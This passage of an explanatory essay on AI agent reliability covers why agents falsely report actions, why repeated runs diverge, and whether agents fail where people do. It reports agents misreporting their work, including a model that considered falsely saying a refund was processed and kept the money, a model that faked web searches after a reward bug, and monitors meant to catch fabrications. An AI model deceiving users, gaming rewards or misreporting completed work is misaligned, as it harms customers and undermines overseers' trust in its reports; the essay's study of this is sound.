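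"Fabrication" is also a harsh word for the $32,000 figure. The agent didn't invent an action or a result, and an accountant who saw the same half of the table might well have made the same mistake. It is stranger when an agent receives only a refusal and still reports a specific wrong figure, though this happened less often.

Kaynar and colleagues then tried to catch the false answers with a monitor. Part of it was ordinary code, which rejected an answer if none of its main values appeared in any tool output, and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. A second language model, stronger than any of the agents, monitored the run after an error and could give advice. Together, the code and the model reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

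The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Recalculating the revenue gives $32,000 again, because the code uses the same half of the table as the agent. A successful check would need an independent fact, such as the number of rows in the database. Telling agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

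Written reasoning helped agents avoid fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without reasoning first, fabrication rose to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

### What training rewards

Faulty tools explain what an agent gets wrong, but not why it so often gives a confident answer when it could admit that it lacks the information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this behavior to training and to the tests developers use to judge their models.

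The argument by Kalai and colleagues starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Some facts, such as spellings, follow a pattern that a model can learn, but others, such as a stranger's birthday, do not. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that has only been pretrained will make errors on facts without a pattern, even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

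Developers then train models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Students in the same position guess. Let *c* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. The expected scores are:

score for guessing = *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = *c*

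score for "I don't know" = 0

Guessing is better whenever *c* is above zero, so a model with a 5% chance of being right should still answer. A penalty of *L* points for each wrong answer changes the result:

score for guessing = *c* − (1 − *c*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *c* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

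Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, in which agents repair software. Such grading can rank a model higher even when it makes more errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. The researchers propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is one.

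The argument needs another step to explain false reports of actions. A guess at a birthday may be right, but "I have refunded you" can't be true if no refund request exists. Suppose a program grades the airline's agent in training by checking the payment records. It gives zero to both a false claim of success and an honest admission of failure, so it neither rewards nor punishes the lie. Training rewards false reports only when the grader reads the agent's message without checking it against the records. Advani's model judges, which treated confident wording as a sign of completion, would be graders of this kind.

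Some evidence suggests that training rewards false reports in practice. According to Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), deception about tool use can become more common after a model is trained with rewards it can game. A passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader says OpenAI found that a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of the web browser, and that the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This habit made up most of the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI found in the model after release.

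Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence in each answer and added a penalty for misplaced confidence to the usual reward for being right. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so it is 0.81 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence and 0.01 for one given with 10% confidence. Models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

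Guessing at facts and falsely reporting actions should be treated as separate habits. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained from factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. But it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. If a single willingness to bluff caused both behaviors, both should have increased.

### Lying, error or role-play?

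A lie is ordinarily a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Researchers often define deception without reference to the speaker's beliefs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of such behaviour, defines it as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, and reserves "confabulation" for plausible falsehoods produced without intent. By this definition of deception, an airline's agent that regularly announces refunds that don't exist is deceptive, whatever happens inside the model. The cause still matters for fixing the problem, because better error messages can help an agent that has misread its data, but not one that hides a failure it has correctly identified.

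The clearest evidence of a knowing falsehood comes from a model's written reasoning. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model describes how the agent promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't send it. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that it hadn't made the payment. It considered telling her that the refund "was processed", called that dishonest, and then leaned towards keeping the money because "every dollar counts". Missing data or a faulty tool can't explain this. Under the prompt, only the model's bank balance counted. Anthropic warns developers about such wording, though how much the prompt contributed is uncertain.

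Most false reports come with no such confession, and its absence proves little, since a model may not write down everything that affects its output. Researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's researchers at first suspected deception because they found patterns of internal activity that they associate with it.

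By tracing the internal activity that produced the number, the researchers found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it came to report the tool's result, it gave this earlier answer instead of the 492 in the tool's output. The false report therefore began as a mix-up between two numbers. But the patterns associated with deception became active after the model had written 491, and when the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced questions such as "are you sure?". Anthropic concludes that the model registered the discrepancy after making it, much as a person might misread a figure aloud, notice, and let it stand. Anthropic's conclusion rests on researchers' labels for internal patterns, which show what the activity is associated with but can't by themselves establish an intention.

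A simpler method is to ask the model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested two small models trained to persuade, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers showed each model a claim it had fabricated and asked it to assess the claim, once outside the conversation and once in the role it had been playing. The models were worse at recognising their fabrications in the role, and became worse at it as training went on. They could identify some fabrications as false but not others, so the study attributes the fabrications to a mixture of deception and error. The poorer recognition in the role also gives a supervisor a reason to distrust an agent that confirms its own report in the same conversation.

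A model's internal activity can sometimes be used to detect an error that its output doesn't reveal. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reports a detector that reads the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. It separated correct tool calls from faulty ones with 86% accuracy but caught only 53% of the faulty ones. Such a signal doesn't show that the faulty calls were lies, just as a rise in a person's pulse before a mistake doesn't show that the person knew anything was wrong.

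Another possible explanation is role-play. Models learn to write from human text, in which customer service messages near the end of a case usually say that the work is done. A model may say the same because it suits the role. If so, its false claims should be ones that would be true of a human worker, and it should make them even when nobody could believe them and it gains nothing. o3's claim to own a laptop fits this well. If training has rewarded false reports, they should instead be most common where they would impress a grader who can't check them, as with GPT-5.1's pretended searches. Neither explanation fits a model that tells a customer her balance is "[REDACTED]", since a plausible clerk wouldn't say that and the model gains nothing by it. The model seems simply to have failed to notice that the balance was missing.

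An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the task the same and changing what the model would gain from a false report. A model that lies strategically should lie less when told that someone will check the payment records. That warning should have much less effect on false reports caused by role-play or error, and clearer data should most reduce those caused by error. On present evidence, all of these causes occur. The experiments with faulty tools, which supply most of the numbers, mainly show errors that can be explained without any intent to deceive, while the vending-machine case shows that a model can also know the truth and consider hiding it. These tendencies can change independently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had improved at reporting finished work but was more willing than recent models to assert harmless-seeming falsehoods when instructed to.

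### People who report things they never did

People also sincerely describe actions that never happened. The best-known cases are patients with severe amnesia, such as that caused by Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking. A patient who hasn't left the ward for weeks may tell a doctor about that morning's journey to work. Neurologists call this confabulation, and AI researchers now use the word too. The patient's account is fluent and would have been true on many mornings earlier in their life, much as "your refund is on its way" would be true at the end of many customer service cases.

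Healthy people can do something similar. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time people didn't notice the swap and went on to explain a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Anthropic's test of coding summaries is similar, because it places another model's work in the context as if the model under test had done it. However, the experimenters gave people false evidence, whereas many agents make false reports when the context contains only accurate evidence.

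Imagination inflation is a closer match, because it concerns actions. In *Imagination Inflation for Action Events*, Goff and Roediger (1998) had people hear descriptions of simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and perform only some of them. In a later session, people imagined performing various actions, up to five times each. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say afterwards that they had performed it in the first session. Memories of doing and of imagining are similar enough for people to confuse them. There is a similar risk in an agent's context, where the model's plan to issue a refund and the payment system's confirmation of one are both text. In Gurram's runs, the model wrote down the result it expected, and the harness passed that text on as the actual result.

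So false reports of actions don't fit the first meaning of "no human analogue", which is a kind of error that people never make. They are unusual because an agent often has an exact record of its own tool calls in its context while it writes the false report, and may be perfectly able to read it. The amnesic patient can't consult a record of the morning, and Goff and Roediger's subjects had to rely on memories that had become misleading. Among competent workers, the nearest case is perhaps the inspector who ticks a box from habit with the unfinished job in plain view, though the inspector seldom goes on to invent a measurement.

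Agents also respond differently to help than amnesic patients do. Sethi and colleagues removed most of the dishonest responses by asking the model for one extra line. This worked because the evidence of failure was already in the context and the model only had to use it. Asking an amnesic patient to mark each memory "OK" or "FAILED" would achieve little, since the patient has nothing to check the memory against.

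## Why does the same agent pass and then fail the same task?

An agent can fail a task it has already done correctly, whereas a manager who has seen a clerk issue a refund correctly expects her to be able to do it again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* illustrates this inconsistency with an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies it on two others, though the request, the policy and the model's weights are the same each time. The variation enters when software turns the model's calculations into text, and it grows as the agent acts on that text.

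### Chance in the choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After the words "This ticket is", the model might give "eligible" a probability of 0.7 and "ineligible" 0.3. The same agent would then tell some passengers that their ticket is eligible and others that it is ineligible.

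A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Most providers set the temperature to 1 by default, and many reasoning models don't offer the setting.

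Small chances of a different token add up over a run. If 200 tokens each have a 1% chance of coming out differently, the chance that all 200 come out the same is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Most of these differences only affect the phrasing.

### Arithmetic that depends on other users

At a temperature of zero, a model should in theory produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 article for Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding.

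Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences can change which one ranks first.

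A model can answer the same input differently when the server adds numbers in a different order. The order changes because the server handles several users' requests together, as a batch, and divides up the work differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, even though nothing from the other requests enters her context. Many engineers blamed the processor's many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for a model in use. In its test, one large multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same data gave an identical result every time.

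Horace He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between runs isn't necessarily an error.

When Horace He changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies the same explanation to SGLang, another program for running models, and reports two separate training runs with identical curves.

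Repeatable output makes faults much easier to investigate, because an engineer can reproduce a failed run exactly. It improves reliability less, because two passengers with the same problem will describe it in different words, and even a perfectly repeatable agent may treat them differently. The Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that rephrasing the instructions markedly reduced several models' accuracy on open-ended tasks.

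### How a small difference grows

The harness adds each output to the context, so a different token changes the input for everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answers.

Tool results can make two runs differ even more. Suppose the passenger has two bookings. In one run, the agent searches by reference number, finds the cancelled flight and refunds it. In another, it searches by surname, opens the older booking, sees a flight that left on time and refuses the refund. In both runs, every step after the search may be sensible given what the agent has read.

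Two studies looked for the point where runs of the same task diverge. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. About 60% of the first differences between runs occurred within the first two steps. This is less striking given how short the runs were, with even the hard tasks averaging only about three tool calls.

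In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same 200 questions ten times each, for 8,000 runs in total. Each question required facts from more than one passage, and the agent could search for titles, retrieve texts and submit an answer. On about half of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B's runs first diverged at the second step. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, this happened on only 4% to 6% of questions, so early divergence seems to be specific to particular models.

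### Two agents that both pass 80% of tasks

To measure this variation, researchers start from the per-task success probability, *p*, which is the share of identical runs of one task that an agent would pass. Two common measures extend it to *k* independent runs:

pass@k = chance of at least one success in *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = chance of success in all *k* runs = *p*^*k*

A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that has thorough tests. Pass^k is more informative for refunds, where every attempt affects a customer.

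Outcome consistency measures how regular the results are, whether they are good or bad:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if its result never changes and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

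Suppose agent A always passes the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of passing any task each time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Running each task once doesn't distinguish these agents, but an airline should treat them very differently. It can find out which requests agent A fails and send those to its staff, whereas agent B could fail any request. Retrying would fix nearly all of B's failures, but only if the airline can recognise a failure before any money moves.

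Real agents fall somewhere between the two. The company Sierra built τ-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, in 2024 partly to test whether agents could repeat a success. In a τ-bench result that Mehta cites, GPT-4o passed 60% of tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. If it had a 0.6 chance of passing every task, like agent B, it would have passed fewer than 2% on all eight. It must have passed some tasks almost every time and been unpredictable on others.

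### What 15 models did on repeated tasks

The Princeton researchers applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They planned five runs of each task, setting the temperature to zero where they could and leaving reasoning models on their default settings.

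They describe outcome consistency as low for every model. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives overall scores from 0.55 to 0.87. (An earlier version of the study scored any task with mixed results as 0, so figures from before the correction are too low.)

These scores are hard to interpret without the accuracy figures. An agent that passes 80% of its tasks can't score below 0.36, but one that passes half of them can score anything from 0 to 1. The agent with the lowest score on the tracker, 0.55, passed about half of its tasks. The least accurate agent passed only 16.7% but scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently.

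GPT-5.5 can be compared with agents A and B because its average on the airline tasks was almost the same as theirs. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.83, which is closer to A's than to B's. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that much weaker 2024 model 20.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Both pairs of figures fit three runs per task, fewer than the planned five. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on 7, a small difference given that GPT-5.5's accuracy was almost four times as high.

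Using only a few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B would pass all five runs on a third of its tasks, and those tasks would get a perfect consistency score. Its expected outcome consistency would be 0.49 over five runs and 0.57 over three, although the true value is 0.36. Correcting for this bias lowers GPT-5.5's score from 0.83 to about 0.74, assuming three runs, which is still slightly closer to agent A's score than to B's.

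Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to do a task, so its runs can differ more. Smaller models may also score well on outcome consistency because they fail more tasks on every run, and the measure counts repeated failure as consistency.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks and one harness for each, and another harness could give different results. The researchers warn that a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher setting. Some of the variation may come from outside the agent, because GAIA tasks use the live web and a language model plays the customer in τ-bench.

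### Same tools, different details

Agents may also reach the same result by different routes. In the Princeton study, agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) but varied more in the order (0.58 to 0.78). Yagubyan used much the same measure of order and found an average of 0.87, even at a temperature of 1. The order probably varied less because the office tasks were short, with few ways to arrange the steps.

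The arguments passed to the tools, such as a search phrase or a date, varied more between runs than the sequence of tools did. Yagubyan's agreement score for the arguments was 0.69. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counts the arguments as completely different whenever two runs call different tools at the same step. The final messages almost never matched word for word, even when the tool sequences were identical.

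Tasks with stable tool sequences had a 90% success rate, compared with 61% for the rest. Stable tool arguments made no clear difference, and Yagubyan concludes that varying them is harmless. That is plausible for an agent that searches for "alice" in one run and "Alice" in the next, but it would be a dangerous rule for an airline, because a refund amount is also an argument. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations the Princeton researchers found on τ-bench.

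The wording of the task affected the arguments more than the choice of model did. Agreement fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a vague request has several good answers.

### Is a steady agent a correct one?

Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used in ten attempts at a question. The averages ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time when they used one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time when they used four or more.

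Difficulty explains much of this gap, since agents tend to take similar steps each time and answer correctly when a question is easy. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by the four models' average success rate. On the hard questions, three of the models instead did worse when they were consistent.

The reversal depends on the scoring. The first method compared strings of text, so it marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong when the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". A question with this problem would look hard and the models would look consistently wrong, because every model that answered it correctly would lose the point. Under a method that allowed for partly matching wording, consistent runs did better on hard questions too. But about 70% of the consistent answers that the first method had marked wrong on hard questions really were wrong. Consistency is weaker evidence of a correct answer on hard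 questions, where a supervisor most needs it.

The link between consistency and correctness is also weaker for Claude, the best model. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the two were still correlated for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Llama, but not for Claude. Claude was so often both consistent and right that its results had little variation left to analyze.

Repeated errors limit what an operator can gain by running an agent several times. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. It raised their accuracy to 87% or 88%, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose by about one point. Requiring agreement doesn't catch an error that the agent repeats in all three runs, and 61% of Claude's errors came on questions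 where its approach was consistent but its answer was wrong.

### Do longer runs fail more randomly?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several models into a part that is the same on every attempt, called bias, and a part that varies, called variance. For a single pass-or-fail task, the split is:

error = bias² + variance

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

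They then calculated the share of error that comes from variance. For agent A it is zero, because the agent fails the same tasks every time. For agent B it is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%.

The researchers sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and tasks, which included graduate-level science questions and software repairs. The share of error that varied between attempts rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this rise. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random.

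This doesn't establish that length causes randomness. An agent that has made a mistake may take extra steps trying to recover, so the length could be a result of the error. One experiment points toward this explanation. When researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may be a useful warning for a supervisor, even though cutting runs short might not help.

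In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became less random as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions stayed as random or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions their repeated errors fell faster than their random ones, so the random share went up.

Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. An agent that acts on the world can seldom use this remedy, because actions such as issuing a refund can't be repeated and averaged. The findings fit with the more repetitive errors in Mehta's study, where agents took only four or five steps per question, so random differences had less time to build up than in a longer task.

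### People who disagree with themselves

People are less consistent than managers assume, especially in matters of judgment. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe experts who contradict their own earlier opinions, an inconsistency they call occasion noise. At an American wine competition, judges who tasted the same wines more than once gave identical scores to only 18% of them. When software developers estimated the same job on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

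Those experts were choosing a point on a scale, where any small change counts as a disagreement. A clerk issuing a refund does work closer to the procedural tasks that Swain and Guttmann studied, for which they gave a general error estimate of 0.003 per step. Over ten such steps, with no chance to catch a slip, the clerk would have a *p* of 0.97 and an outcome consistency of 0.89. The steadiest agent on Princeton's tracker had almost the same consistency, 0.87, but passed only 79% of its tasks. Many of its failures would fall on tasks it nearly always fails, while the clerk's would be rare and scattered. This comparison is rough because Princeton did not have people attempt the same tasks.

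A fair comparison with people would give one person the same task several times under identical conditions, which is impossible if the person remembers the first attempt. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people to guess facts about the world, then to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either, and the gain was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart, presumably because people had partly forgotten their first guess. People may come closest to starting afresh during transient global amnesia, when they can't form new memories for several hours. Patients often repeat the same few questions in nearly the same words.

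An agent's run normally starts with a new context, so researchers can repeat it as often as they like and measure the agent's variability more easily than a person's. The new context also means that the agent doesn't learn from a trial period. A clerk who handles five refunds successfully will probably be better at the sixth, but an agent's *p* stays the same unless someone changes the model, the harness or the information they supply. Agent B would succeed five times out of five on a third of its tasks.

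## Do agents fail on the tasks people find hard?

Language models do worse on tasks that people find hard, but the relation is loose. They solve many tasks that people can't and fail some that most people find easy. Schneier and Sanders's view that model errors come at seemingly random times is therefore wrong if it means that the errors have nothing to do with human difficulty. The relation matters because an airline that can't eliminate its agent's failures may still be able to predict where they will occur. If the agent fails mainly on requests that a clerk would also find hard, the airline can send those to its staff and leave the rest to the agent.

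### Measuring shared errors

Two decision makers will fail on some of the same tasks by chance, so researchers first calculate how much overlap chance would produce. Suppose a clerk and an agent handle the same 100 requests and each gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, the probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their expected agreement, the share of requests that both get right or both get wrong, is therefore 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

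Error consistency compares this figure with the agreement that researchers observe. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure in *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

error consistency (κ) = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the clerk and the agent agree on 80 of the 100 requests, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.375. They then fail together on 10 requests, instead of the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on the same 20 requests, a κ of 0 that their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a negative κ that they overlap less than that.

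The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also counts shared successes. Geirhos and colleagues chose the name because accurate decision makers agree on most tasks, so their few errors are the most informative about how they work. The measure also can't reach 1 when two decision makers differ in accuracy. An agent that fails 5% of tasks can't share all the errors of a person who fails 40%, so their κ must stay well below 1 even if the person also fails every task the agent fails.

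### Failures on easy questions

In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in *Nature*. They tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the results with how hard people found each question. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even the most advanced models, which solved some of the hardest questions, had no range of easy questions that they answered without error. A companion document gives dozens of examples of similar behaviour in slightly later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples can't show how common the behaviour was, and the models are now old.

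Later evidence suggests that failures on easy questions have become rare, at least in exams. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, more than 4,000 exam questions with difficulty data from real test-takers. They ranked the questions twice, by how hard students found them and by how many models got them wrong. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

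| Exam | Rank correlation | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are weak, but the other two columns show that the mismatch is almost entirely in one direction. Many of the students' hardest questions are easy for models, and models almost never collectively fail the students' easiest ones. The medical exam has the lowest correlation partly because three quarters of its questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, which leaves few differences in difficulty to compare with the students'.

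The last column counts only questions that most of the models failed, so it would miss an easy question that one agent failed and the other 20 passed. A company using that agent gets no benefit from the others. GPT-5 failed between 2% and 8% of the questions on each exam, and the table doesn't show how many of those were easy.

### Tasks that take people longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on whole tasks rather than exam questions with a single answer. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its approach goes back to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times those who succeed, and runs each agent several times on the same tasks.

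Agents pass fewer tasks as human completion time rises. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the curve that METR fits to results from about 230 tasks. In a simplified form, it is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1 would pass 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

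The curve describes averages, and individual tasks can be far from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human expert predicts that GPT-5 will pass about half of these tasks, but not which ones. Something else about the tasks must mostly determine which ones it passes, since its results didn't vary on about two thirds of them.

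Human time is also a better guide to difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step for the AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time. Many customer service cases probably fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a supervisor would learn little about how hard a case is for an AI agent from how long it takes a clerk.

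Some of the mismatch may come from errors in measuring how long tasks take people. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and it uses estimates for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that counting failed attempts would raise the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These choices affected the horizons' growth rate much less.

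METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. How hard a task is for an agent therefore depends partly on whether anyone can easily check the result, which matters less for an experienced professional.

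### Dutch clues and missing words

Two studies of word puzzles allow a closer comparison because people and models attempted the same items. For *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles that give three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* fits clues about a football coach, an egg-based drink and a profession (it also means "lawyer"). Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and solved 54% on average. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 88.8%.

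Most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Sol solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people had solved, 93.4% of the 53 that two had solved, and 90.4% of the 47 that one had solved. It did worst on the 43 that none of them had solved, but still solved 72.5% of those. These 43 puzzles made up about a fifth of the test and more than half of Sol's failures.

The table below, calculated from Van Noord and Voors's results, compares a model's errors with those of another person. It gives the chance that a third person or a model would solve a puzzle that two people had both solved or both failed. The last column gives error consistency with a single person.

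| | Solves puzzles that two people solved | Solves puzzles that two people missed | Error consistency with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third person | 76% | 27% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 36% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 59.2% of the puzzles, not much more than people did. Its errors overlapped with a person's almost as much as two people's errors did with each other, and it was no more likely than a third person to fail a puzzle that two people had solved. It would be hard to tell GPT-4.1 from another Dutch speaker by looking only at which puzzles each had missed.

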